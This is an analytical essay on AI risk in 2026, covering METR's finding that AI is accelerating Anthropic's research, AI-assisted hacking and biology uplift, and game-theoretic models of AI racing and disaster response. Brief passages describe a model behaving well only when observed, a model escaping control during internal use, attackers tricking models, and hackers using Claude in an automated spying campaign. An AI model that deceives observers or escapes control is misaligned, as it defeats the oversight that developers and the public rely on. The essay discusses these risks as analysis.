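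METR treats the staff's guesses as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up employees does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. If AI made people 12 times faster at half their work and no faster at the rest, they would do the whole job only about 1.85 times as fast, since 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/12) ≈ 1.85.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's speed-up, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. On a simple reading, Anthropic would have moved at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, though it changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the work.

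There are good reasons to doubt that the loop has started. The index covers tasks that are easy to grade, so it may overstate progress on messier work, and Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low. AI progress has also sped up before for other reasons. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best benchmark scores began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around when developers turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. A new training method can evidently almost double the pace without AI doing the research. If something similar explains part of the latest rise, that part may not be self-reinforcing.

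Outsiders cannot settle the question, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to verify, but argued that the details would show rivals how to go faster. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics also question how well METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs.

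Released models are a poor guide to the pace of AI progress. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that someone looking only at these models could argue that progress had barely sped up, apart from one jump in the spring. METR's team had not expected to find much, but the acceleration became clear once they included unreleased models. Two weeks later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most useful for AI research are also getting harder to measure in public models.

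A companion report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), again judged that July's models posed a low catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. On November 10, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. If METR is right about both the risk and the pace, the capability limits that kept Anthropic's models safe in July are disappearing about twice as fast as they would have at the old pace.

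### Dangerous abilities in more hands

Often only a few experts have a dangerous skill at first. Then paying customers can get it from a frontier model, rival developers catch up, and cheaper models with the same skill follow, some with open weights. At each stage, an attack costs less and more people could carry one out. Even if only a tiny, constant share of them want to do harm, the number of attackers grows.

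Hacking is the clearest example. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. On December 5, Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026) reported that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October.

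None of these figures isolates AI's contribution. Many of the Japanese breaches are thought to involve AI, but the count covers all unauthorised access. The British centre found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel. It said good security practice would prevent nearly all of them. This fits the view in Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* that new risks usually resemble old ones and need less sweeping remedies than alarmed people suppose. But many hospitals and town halls cannot afford full-time security staff. The falling cost of attacks matters most for them, because attackers who once ignored small targets may now find them worth the effort.

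Biology has looked different so far. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with or without help from AI models. The help did not significantly change whether they completed a core set of tasks. An attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information, and the trial suggests that a chatbot did not easily make up for the lack of skill. The trial did not test how much AI could help a trained biologist. The models were also more than a year old by December 2026, and a trial of this size could miss a modest benefit.

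Amodei is more worried. In a reply to a critic, reprinted in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, he writes that Anthropic has seen concerning results in its own trials of its models' help with biology and has blocked potential attempts to use them for bioweapons. A blocked attempt is evidence that somebody may have wanted to do harm, but not that the model's help would have been decisive. Anthropic's biological filters are so strict that researchers joke about them, and he says competitors use that strictness to win customers. But according to ai.rud.is, the company went eleven months without noticing a gap in its chemical and biological safeguards.

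The danger may depend more on the least careful developer than on the average one. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist interviewed in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), thinks any very large AI-enabled terrorist attack would probably involve either a poorly protected closed model or an open-weight one. His group counts an attack as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

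### Systems that people cannot easily withdraw

Dependence usually begins with a reasonable choice. A hospital that uses AI to read mammograms needs less of its radiologists' time, as the Swedish trial found. If it then trains and hires fewer radiologists, after some years it can no longer go back to having two of them read every mammogram. Managers who would once have switched off faulty software now have to weigh the fault against the harm of cancelling thousands of screenings, and they may decide to keep using it.

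Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, worries more about people becoming dependent on AI than about an AI takeover. He argues that AI agents are now far more capable than reliable, and that their unreliability protects people from the worst scenarios for now. But he adds that most ways of making AI reliable involve rebuilding human work around it. If he is right, the improvements that make a system safer to use also make it harder to give up.

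AI companies could become dependent in the same way. Chan and colleagues warn that as people do less of the research, they could lose the expertise they need to find and fix problems. In government, automating key functions could let a leader seize or keep power with the cooperation of fewer officials. The spread of hacking tools adds to the problem, because an organisation that relies on AI to repel constant AI-aided attacks cannot safely switch it off, even after finding something wrong with it.

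The evidence for this mechanism is mostly indirect. Competition also works against it, since customers who distrust one company's model can often switch to another. But switching does not help if rival models have the same fault or if nobody remembers how to do the work without AI.

### How wide use makes AI safer

Wide use can also expose faults while they are small. Suppose a fault appears once in every million conversations. A developer who runs 10,000 tests has about a 1% chance of seeing it, while a service with 100 million conversations a day will produce it about 100 times on the first day. Users complain, researchers investigate and the developer repairs the model before anyone trusts it with more important work.

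Waymo's driverless taxis are evidence for learning through use, but not necessarily for doing it fast. According to Skorburg, the company spent more than a decade developing its cars before it opened its fully driverless service to the public. It began in suburban Phoenix, with sunny weather, new roads and safety drivers, and used what it learned there to train better models. By June 2026 its cars had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver and had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same roads. Skorburg contrasts this gradual rollout with today's AI agents, which companies release to the public well before they are reliable.

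*It's 2030 and we fucked up* applies the argument to frontier models. Restricting the best ones to laboratories and security agencies would confine them to the most sensitive work, where a failure could go unnoticed because few people would be watching. Public access brings millions of users and independent scrutiny. It can also deter misuse if companies monitor how the models are used. A North Korean officer has little reason not to ask an American model for help if he expects only a refusal, but he might hold back if he fears that the request will expose the whole plan.

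The same author expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in computer security, at least in the long run. Companies have often put new features ahead of security because programmers' time is expensive. If writing code costs almost nothing, a company can afford both, and even a small charity could have AI agents installing patches and watching its network day and night. But attackers may adopt the tools first, so defenders need a head start.

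In April 2026, Anthropic kept its new Claude Mythos Preview from general release, citing a leap in hacking ability. Through Project Glasswing, it offered the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, writes that the company first had models of this class in February but did not make one generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards. He says that many companies secured their systems in the meantime, and that Anthropic probably lost a good part of its lead by waiting.

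It is uncertain how much of a head start defenders got. On CyberGym, a test of hacking skill, Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and the publicly available GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%, according to Point Estimate's *How good is Mythos?*. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of trend, but was unclear on how much better Mythos is at finding them in practice. The autumn attacks do not show whether Glasswing worked, since nobody knows how many there would have been without it. Glasswing is also a strange example to use in favour of speed, because defenders benefited from Anthropic making everyone else wait.

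### When the first serious fault cannot be undone

Learning through use works only if people can survive a fault, notice it and repair it. A taxi company can recall its cars after a crash. But if a model gives out a working recipe for a pathogen 100 times on its first day, correcting it that evening may be too late. Chan and colleagues point out that viruses copy and spread themselves, while people have to manufacture vaccines, distribute them and give them to one patient at a time. Even if AI sped up the design of both viruses and vaccines, the defence could still be too slow. Defenders have a better chance of keeping up in computer security, where attack and defence are both mostly digital.

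Misalignment can also prevent developers from learning from small faults. A model that behaves well whenever it might be observed would show no small faults, and its first visible failure could be serious. Companies also use their strongest models internally before the public sees them, so public scrutiny would come too late if a model escaped control during that period.

Fast development makes both problems worse because it leaves less time to fix faults. If AI made a year's progress, by today's pace, every five weeks, a model with a fault that took three months to investigate would be more than two years out of date by the time the investigation ended. The case for speed is therefore strongest where harm is local and progress is steady, as with driverless taxis or diagnostic software, and weakest where the danger comes from engineered diseases or AI that conducts its own research.

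### Do visible benefits win public support?

The fast world depends on the public tolerating all this, and its supporters often assume that people will accept it once they see the benefits. *It's 2030* calls this "show, not tell" and says Americans could warm to AI if it brought them tangible benefits and someone addressed their fears about jobs.

So far, familiarity has not had that effect in the United States. ChatGPT alone has nearly a billion users worldwide, yet AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) found that 64% of American adults held this view, including majorities of both parties. Only 8% thought development was too slow. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) found this pattern in all five surveys it compared. In one, a Quinnipiac poll from September, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that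 future AI could threaten human survival.

Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), which covered 32 countries, found more excitement about AI in Asia and Latin America and more nervousness in Europe and North America. Hostility to AI is therefore not inevitable. But the survey cannot show that visible benefits explain the difference, because these regions also differ in their economies, politics and news media.

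The polls do not refute the assumption either, since someone can value a chatbot and still want its makers to slow down. The benefits that might change most minds, such as new cures, have also barely arrived. This timing is a problem for supporters of speed, because AI-aided attacks rose this autumn while most AI-designed drugs are years from reaching patients. If the public loses patience before those benefits arrive, voters may demand restrictions even without a disaster. *It's 2030* warns of a badly aimed backlash that would keep AI out of hospitals and driverless cars while governments hurried it into weapons.

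## Would a disaster stop competitors from racing?

Even when voters want restraint, a company or government that expects its rivals to carry on may not want to be the only one to stop. David Tan, a finance researcher, argues that an AI disaster would not break this deadlock, despite a common hope that it would do so by frightening everyone at once. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, his paper (December 2025, revised May 2026), models two rivals racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every kind of mental work people do. In the model, a worse catastrophe does not make either rival more patient.

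### Why the size of the loss cancels out

The rival that deploys first is the leader, and the other is the follower. V is the value of the prize, I is the cost of deploying, and π is the probability that the AI turns out to be safe. If it doesn't, each rival suffers a loss of D. S is the follower's share of the prize. The expected payoffs are:

Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

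The expected loss, (1 − π)D, is the same for both, because a catastrophe would hit the rival that waited just as hard. A rival deciding whether to go first compares the two payoffs, so this term cancels. That leaves (1 − 2S)πV = I, and going first is better than following once V exceeds

I / ((1 − 2S)π).

D has disappeared. It still matters to whether deploying is worthwhile at all. The leader's own expected payoff is positive only if V exceeds

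(I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π).

A social planner who counted both rivals' losses would wait until V exceeded

(I + 2(1 − π)D) / π.

Suppose I is 10, π is 0.9, D is 1,000 and S is 0, so the winner takes everything. The three thresholds are then about 11, 122 and 233. With a prize of 50, the leader's expected payoff is −65 and the follower's is −100. Each would rather lead than follow, even though both expect a loss. Tan calls the range between the first two thresholds the "suicide region". Doubling D leaves the first threshold at 11 and raises the others to 233 and 456, so a worse catastrophe widens this region.

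Racing is harmful in the model because safety research takes time. Tan assumes that π rises as the rivals wait, but more and more slowly. If one year of research brought π to 50%, reaching 90% would take about 3.3 years. A rival that deploys at the first opportunity gives up most of that improvement. Even a rival that waited until its expected payoff was positive would deploy earlier than the planner would, because it would ignore the other rival's losses. The planner's threshold is too low if other countries would also suffer. If they stood to lose another 1,000 in total, a threshold that included their losses would be 344.

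Under nuclear deterrence, by contrast, a state that holds back from a first strike can expect peace to continue, so it avoids the loss by waiting. With the same numbers, the threshold for striking first would be 122, and it would rise with D. In the Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy*, Tan applies this contrast to the United States and China and concludes that the prospect of mutual destruction will not restrain an AI race the way it restrained the nuclear one.

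Rivals who each think themselves the safer one have even more reason to hurry. When the winner takes everything, the threshold for going first becomes

(I − D × safety gap) / π,

where π is now a rival's estimate of its own chance of deploying safely and the safety gap is how far that exceeds its estimate for the other. If a state puts its own chance at 90% and its rival's at 89.5%, its threshold falls from 11 to about 5.6. With a gap of one percentage point it falls to zero, and the state would deploy even for a worthless prize, just to stop its rival from doing so. D counts again here, but a larger D speeds up the race. Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by Amodei, Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI.

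The effect of a disaster could therefore depend on who caused it. Suppose one state's AI is to blame, and both states now put that state's chance of deploying safely at 80% and its rival's at 90%. The disaster would slow down the first state, whose threshold rises to about 138, and speed up its rival, whose threshold falls below zero.

### Changing what winners and losers get

Since fear alone has no effect in the model, Tan proposes changing the payoffs, for example through private liability. Before deploying, a developer would put a large sum into escrow or a catastrophe bond, which it would forfeit if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. Only the leader can lose this deposit, so, unlike fear, it does not cancel out. Tan calculates that a deposit of 2D, or 2,000 in the example, would raise the threshold for going first to the planner's 233.

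He accepts that nobody could post a deposit of twice the cost of global ruin, and he treats the result as a direction to move in. A deposit of 200 would still raise the threshold from 11 to 33. The proposal may also be more practical than his formula suggests. In the formula, a developer loses the deposit only if the AI proves unsafe, but under his scheme an uncertified developer would lose it whatever happened. If the loss were certain, a deposit of 200 would be enough to raise the threshold to 233. The scheme would then work only as well as the safety certificate, and two governments would have to accept an authority able to take their money.

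The other remedy is to share the prize, for example through a windfall clause, an agreement to redistribute the profits from AGI. The follower's share has to be at least

(1 − π)D / (I + 2(1 − π)D),

which is about 0.48 in the example. At that share all three thresholds meet at 233. Smaller shares do much less. Giving the follower a fifth of the prize raises the threshold for going first only from 11 to 19, and giving it two-fifths raises it to 56.

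But a promise to hand over almost half the prize is hard to believe, because if AGI made the winner as dominant as Tan assumes, nobody could force it to keep that promise. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) instead seeks stability through resilience, drawing on the measures that steadied the nuclear rivalry. A country that expects to survive coming second has less reason to rush and does not need the winner's goodwill.

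Monitoring has mixed effects in Tan's model. If inspections reliably show that a rival is years from AGI, a state can take its time over safety. But inspections could also reveal that the rival is close, and a state that expects to lose everything might then rush out an unsafe system. Tan calls this the "breakout" problem, and therefore wants monitoring combined with prize-sharing. The deposit scheme also needs inspectors, to issue the certificates.

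### What if nobody deploys?

The argument is weakest in its estimate of the follower's payoff, which assumes that somebody deploys. The follower in the example loses 100 because its rival deployed. If both waited, neither would gain or lose anything. The table below adds this possibility, with a prize of 50. It shows the expected payoff to the state choosing the row, and assumes that if both race, each has an even chance of leading.

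| | Rival waits | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | −100 |
| Race | −65 | −82.5 |

A competitor does best to race if its rival is racing, as Tan says, but it does better to wait if its rival will wait too. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag if both stay at their posts, but who will each go after a rabbit if they expect the other to leave. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced.

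*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay that restores "nobody builds it" as an option, calculates when mutual restraint becomes stable. If catastrophe is k times as bad as winning is good, this happens once the probability of catastrophe exceeds 1/(1 + k). That threshold is 10% if catastrophe is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. It does not depend on how bad losing the race would be, although fear of losing makes it riskier to trust a rival.

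The essay notes that Amodei and Musk have both put the probability of catastrophe at 10% or more, so by their own estimates restraint could be stable. One commenter objected that a leader might value winning far more than the essay supposes, because advanced AI could let them live almost indefinitely instead of dying of old age. If winning were as good as catastrophe is bad, restraint would be stable only if the probability of catastrophe were above 50%.

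With this option restored, the size of the loss matters again. If the prize is 200 and D is 1,000, a state that races alone can expect to gain 70, so both would race. If a disaster convinced them that D was really 2,000, a state could expect to lose 30 by racing alone, and each would prefer to wait if the other did. The disaster would turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, even though Tan's threshold for going first would still be 11.

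A disaster could also lower people's estimate of π, for instance by revealing that safety tests had missed something important. At a π of 0.5, the threshold rises to 20 for going first and to 1,020 for a positive expected payoff. In Tan's model, that would restrain only rivals whose prize was worth between 11 and 20. The effect is much larger if both sides can wait. For a prize of 50, the last column below shows how likely the rival must be to wait for a state to do the same.

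| Beliefs | Going first | Positive expected payoff | Social planner | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the disaster | 11 | 122 | 233 | 21% |
| D doubles to 2,000 | 11 | 233 | 456 | 10% |
| π falls to 0.5 | 20 | 1,020 | 2,020 | 2% |

The larger the prize, the more each state must trust the other to wait. In the example with a prize of 200, each would have to be about 74% sure that the other would wait, even after the disaster. If a state is certain that its rival will race, no disaster is large enough to change its best reply. Tan uses this point to defend his assumption, writing that his model describes a race already under way, in which each side assumes the other will keep accelerating. He cites the acceleration of 2024 and 2025, which continued while experts warned of extinction.

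Another possible explanation for that acceleration is that the people in charge did not believe the warnings. If so, a disaster could affect them a great deal. It would have little effect on people who believed the warnings but raced anyway because they did not trust their rivals. A very public disaster might still help a little, since each side would know that the other had seen it.

### When careful development is stable

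Restraint is more likely in a model from RAND, an American research organisation. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) describes two countries that choose at the same time between a baseline path to AGI and an accelerated one with less attention to risk. Restraint here means developing AGI carefully, because one of the two countries always builds it in the model. The first to build it receives A, and the other receives a smaller amount, B. If both choose the same path, each is equally likely to be first. If only one accelerates, the careful country's chance of being first falls to x. Acceleration by either country reduces both countries' payoffs by c.

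A country that accelerates alone therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c, the shared cost. If the gain is larger, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and both accelerate. If c is larger, mutual restraint is stable. Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.25. The gain from accelerating alone is 0.25 × 80, or 20, so restraint is stable if c is 30 but not if it is 10. A shared cost of half the first-mover advantage, or 40 here, would always be enough to make restraint stable, since x cannot be below zero.

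When the other country is already accelerating, c cancels just as D does in Tan's model, because both countries will incur it anyway, so mutual acceleration is always stable too. The two models imply the same response to a racing rival but differ on whether a careful rival is realistic.

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in every round until one of them reaches AGI. Let p be the probability that nobody reaches it in a given round. C is what each country earns in such a round if both are careful, and F is what a country earns by accelerating alone. If each country commits itself to one path, restraint is stable when

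((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F.

When c is 10, the second bracket in the example is also 10. Careful development then has to yield only about 1.1 more per round than accelerating alone if p is 0.9, but 10 more if p is 0.5. Restraint becomes harder to sustain as AGI approaches, which resembles Tan's breakout problem. METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before is a reason to think p is falling.

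Countries can also threaten to answer any acceleration by accelerating permanently themselves. This threat may keep them careful even when cheating would benefit them in the short run, provided AGI is far enough away and they can detect cheating. But repeated interaction may not help. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* starts with a contest of mutual sabotage, in which repeated play makes the rivalry worse. It finds conditions for cooperation only after adding cumulative risks such as misuse and misalignment.

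To reach the cooperative result in their model, Abraham and colleagues also assume that both countries judge the danger alike, which they recognise may be untrue. After a disaster in an American laboratory, China might blame poor American engineering and see no reason to reconsider its own. The United States could react the same way to a disaster in a Chinese laboratory.

### How long does a lead last?

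Both models depend on how much worse it is to come second. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Abiri (2025) argues that governments overrate the value of a lead, because AI capabilities spread within months. He cites Stanford University's AI Index, in which the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 9.26% in January 2024 to 1.70% in February 2025, while the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure. Abiri attributes the spread to falling costs, open publication, leaks, and researchers changing employers. The cost of training a model as good as GPT-3 fell from $4.6 million in 2020 to $450,000 in 2022. He also thinks American controls on chip exports pushed Chinese developers to become more efficient.

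If he is right, racing brings a brief advantage and a lasting danger. A − B would then be small in RAND's terms, and S would be well above zero in Tan's.

Later evidence partly supports this. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14, and that every model at the frontier in that time was American. The American lead has never been long enough to shut China out, but China has not caught up. The gap also varies. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) reports that in July, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot practically matched Anthropic's most advanced model at a fraction of the cost. By November, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, the best Chinese model scored 47 on one index of capability against 65 for the best American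 one, and the gap could grow to about nine months.

A short lead could still be decisive if AI began to speed up its own development. At ten times today's pace, seven months would bring almost six years of progress. Abiri accepts that racing might be rational if even a year of superiority brought decisive strategic benefits. His evidence is about models that did not speed up their own development, so it cannot rule out a winner-takes-all race later.

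Another reason to doubt that a follower would overtake a leader that slowed down is that the follower learns from the leader's work. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind but would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not learn from American work. Chinese developers train models on the outputs of better American ones, which is called distillation. They also buy training material more cheaply a few months after American companies have paid for it, and copy methods that the Americans have already proved. If American progress slowed, they would have less to copy. ChinaTalk concludes that a slowdown would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

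This matters for Tan's model, in which neither rival learns from the other. The estimate is rough, though, because it rests partly on the 16-fold American advantage in compute and on scarce evidence about distillation. Anthropic says new defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. If those defences keep working, China will fall further behind, but its pace will depend less on America's.

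Governments act on how large they believe the lead is, even if they are wrong. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, formerly Donald Trump's AI adviser, as saying that the United States is only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts". For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would make them comfortable with slowing down, and nobody had a clear answer. She thinks fear of losing matters more to them than the measured gap. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants who thought AGI would bring a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive American response. A disaster would not necessarily change that belief, and might even strengthen it by showing how powerful AI had become.

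### Governments and companies

Tan's assumptions fit the rivalry between the United States and China better than the rivalry between companies.

| Assumption | United States and China | AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| The loser gets almost nothing | Some officials fear it; present leads are too short to show it | Poor fit, since rivals keep customers and catch up |
| Both suffer the same loss | Good fit for a catastrophe, weaker for a local disaster | Good fit for a catastrophe, poor for a disaster that courts can blame on one company |
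| Nobody can penalise the leader | Good fit | Poor fit, since governments can fine or stop a company |
| Somebody will deploy | Uncertain | Good fit unless governments intervene |

Companies have short leads. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. A company that comes second in one generation of models can still sell its product and try again with the next. Each company also has more than one rival, but Tan expects the shared loss to cancel out regardless of the number of rivals.

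Most importantly, a company that causes a disaster can lose money when its rivals don't. Victims sue it, customers leave and prosecutors may charge its managers. These losses have the same effect as Tan's deposit, so a disaster could make companies more careful without any new law. The effect is weaker if the damage exceeds what the company owns, since bankruptcy limits what it can lose. It is also weaker if the public blames the whole industry. A ban on all frontier training would hurt the careful companies as much as the careless one, so the prospect of a ban would give each company little reason to be more careful than its rivals.

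El Financiero reports that since the AI incidents of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have backed some form of slowdown, while neither the Trump administration nor Beijing has seemed willing. The companies' support is weak evidence of restraint, because a company can sincerely want a slowdown that binds everyone and still race until one arrives. But it is what one would expect in a stag hunt, where each side would stop if it were sure the others would too. Governments could give companies that assurance by binding all of them at once. No authority can bind Washington and Beijing in the same way, so they would have to reassure each other.

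## Which disasters bring strict rules?

To bind every AI company by law, a government needs a bill and enough votes in the legislature to pass it. A disaster can persuade enough legislators to vote for one, and in the strict-control scenario, it does. But many crises lead to no new law, and others lead to laws that have little to do with what went wrong.

### How a crisis changes policy

Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for an event that suddenly draws attention to a problem. Thomas Birkland, whose work in the 1990s gave the term its usual definition, limits it to events that are sudden, fairly rare, and either harmful or a sign of greater harm to come. The harm falls on a particular place or group, and officials learn of the event at almost the same time as the public. Officials and companies therefore have little time to agree on a reassuring account before reporters and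 campaigners start asking questions.

Birkland also found that a disaster does little to change policy unless somebody uses it to press for change. The US Congress argued for more than a decade over who should pay for oil spills before passing the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990, 17 months after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska. Environmental groups were already organised and knew what they wanted. Hurricanes usually do far more damage than oil spills, but they led to less debate about prevention because fewer organised groups were pressing for it.

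John Kingdon's theory of policy windows explains why preparation matters. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he describes three streams that usually run separately: problems people want solved, proposals specialists have worked out, and the politics of the moment, including who holds office. A window opens when the three come together, often after a crisis or an election, and it soon closes. That leaves little time to write a good law from scratch, so advocates attach a proposal they already have to the new problem, whether or not it fits.

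*Will there be warning shots?* (If Anyone Builds It, 2025) gives the extreme example of the United States overthrowing the largely unrelated government of Iraq after the attacks of September 11, 2001, because some American officials already wanted to do so. Politicians could similarly use a small disaster involving a fairly simple AI system to ban superintelligence, but only if enough of them already wanted the ban.

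### Eight conditions for an AI warning shot

A 2026 framework for AI warning shots lists eight conditions that an event must meet before it leads governments to restrain the development of superintelligence. The event must be likely to happen, and it must come while governments can still act. It must be visceral, and sudden enough that people don't get used to it gradually. It must also be unexpected, because an event that people had already predicted gives them no reason to change their minds. People must attribute it to AI, rightly or wrongly, and it must produce a backlash against AI development rather than enthusiasm for it. Finally, well-placed advocates must have a response ready.

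These conditions are hard to meet together. If a disaster has happened and each of the other seven conditions independently has an 80% chance of holding, the chance that all seven hold is 0.8^7, or about 21%. If each has a 90% chance, the result is about 48%. The conditions are not really independent, since a sudden event tends to be visceral too, so the true figure is somewhat higher. Repeated disasters would also give governments more chances to respond. With a 21% chance each time, five disasters would have a 69% chance of producing a strong response at least once. But people might get used to disasters before then, and five disasters would do terrible harm even if they led to a law.

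Many experts think the first condition will be met. Semafor reports that 272 experts in an MIT survey gave 18 of 24 types of AI risk a more than 10% chance of causing a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or "civilization-scale" harm before 2030. Such outcomes count as catastrophic in the survey, though humanity could recover from most of them.

### A pandemic, an attack and a military failure

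The table below applies the conditions to three possible disasters. The grades are judgements.

| Condition | AI-aided pandemic | AI-aided attack on infrastructure | Failure of military AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | Uncertain | Yes | Yes |
| Timely | Uncertain | Yes | Yes |
| Visceral | Yes | Yes, if daily life stops | Yes, if the public sees it |
| Sudden | Yes | Uncertain | Yes |
| Unexpected | Yes | Doubtful | Doubtful |
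| Attributed to AI | Doubtful | Probable | Uncertain |
| Backlash against AI | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Response ready | More for biology than for AI | More for computer security than for AI | More for human control of weapons than for AI research |

A pandemic would frighten people more than almost anything else, but they might never learn that AI had helped cause it. Scientists still disagree about where Covid-19 came from. Even if investigators proved that someone had made a virus, they would still have to show that AI's help had mattered. An AI company's records might contain the attacker's questions, but a careful attacker could spread them across several accounts and models, or run an open-weight model privately and leave no company records. A severe pandemic could also occupy governments for a year or more while AI development continued.

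If Anyone Builds It draws a discouraging lesson from Covid-19. Some researchers make viruses more dangerous in order to study them, and experts could not rule out a laboratory accident as the origin of the pandemic. Yet in August 2025 such research continued largely unchecked around the world, although the United States was moving towards ending public funding for it. Governments did impose strict rules during the pandemic, closing schools and borders within weeks, but those rules dealt with the visible spread of the virus, not with research whose role was disputed. After an AI-aided pandemic, governments might likewise restrict travel and check orders for synthetic DNA without restricting the training of frontier AI models.

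An attack on infrastructure would be easier to trace to AI, because AI agents often work faster than any human team could. How strongly people react seems to depend on whether they notice the attack in daily life. In 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, but this made little lasting impression outside the security profession. In 2021 criminals reached only the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, but the company shut its pipeline, drivers queued for petrol and the White House stepped in. However, people have expected worse cyberattacks for years, and each one makes the next less surprising. In October 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’*, hackers took control of refrigerators in hundreds of French supermarkets, spoiling food and starting fires. People didn't know who the hackers were, so they could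 hardly blame AI.

A military AI failure might kill many people in an instant and still not lead to strict rules, because armed forces control most of the evidence. They can blame an officer, an old map or the enemy before anyone examines the software. The victims may also live in a country that can't regulate the software's makers.

### Why a disaster can lead to more AI

All three disasters might not cause a backlash against AI, because AI would look like part of the remedy. After a pandemic, governments would want AI to design vaccines and watch for the next outbreak. After a cyberattack, companies would want AI to find and repair the flaws in their software. Anthropic used this argument in November 2025, when it disclosed that hackers had used its Claude model in a largely automated spying campaign. It said the abilities that made Claude useful to the attackers also made it crucial for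 defence.

If Anyone Builds It expects AI companies to make two further arguments after a terrorist attack with an AI-designed pathogen. They could say that the real danger was AI in the wrong hands, so responsible companies should hurry. If the terrorist had tricked a model into helping, the companies could also say that a more intelligent model would have noticed the trick. Either argument could be sincere, and a better model might well refuse more reliably, but both would turn the disaster into a reason to develop AI faster.

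Military failures have a similar effect because of rivalry. An army that loses confidence in its targeting software still faces opponents who use their own. It is more likely to order a better version than to give the software up, especially if it believes the software saves its soldiers' lives.

The call for more AI would be weakest after a disaster caused by misalignment, with no human attacker to blame. But such a disaster might also be the hardest to recognise. Suppose an AI system running intensive-care equipment began killing patients in many hospitals. One hospital might report a power failure and another a faulty update, while families might suspect murder. By the time investigators connected the deaths, many people would have settled on another explanation or stopped following the story. The deaths could change policy only if people already knew that AI could cause them and how governments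 should respond.

### The school in Minab

The events of 2026 allow a limited test of these ideas. The first was a strike that killed about 120 children at a school in Minab during the US and Israeli war with Iran. After the war began on February 28, Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from the American company Palantir, helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), press reports citing American officials blame the school strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

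Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. In June, The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) reported that Amodei said a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played. If a human did make the final decision, requiring human approval for each strike would not have saved the school. A more useful rule might limit how many targets one officer can approve in an hour, or how old the intelligence behind them can be.

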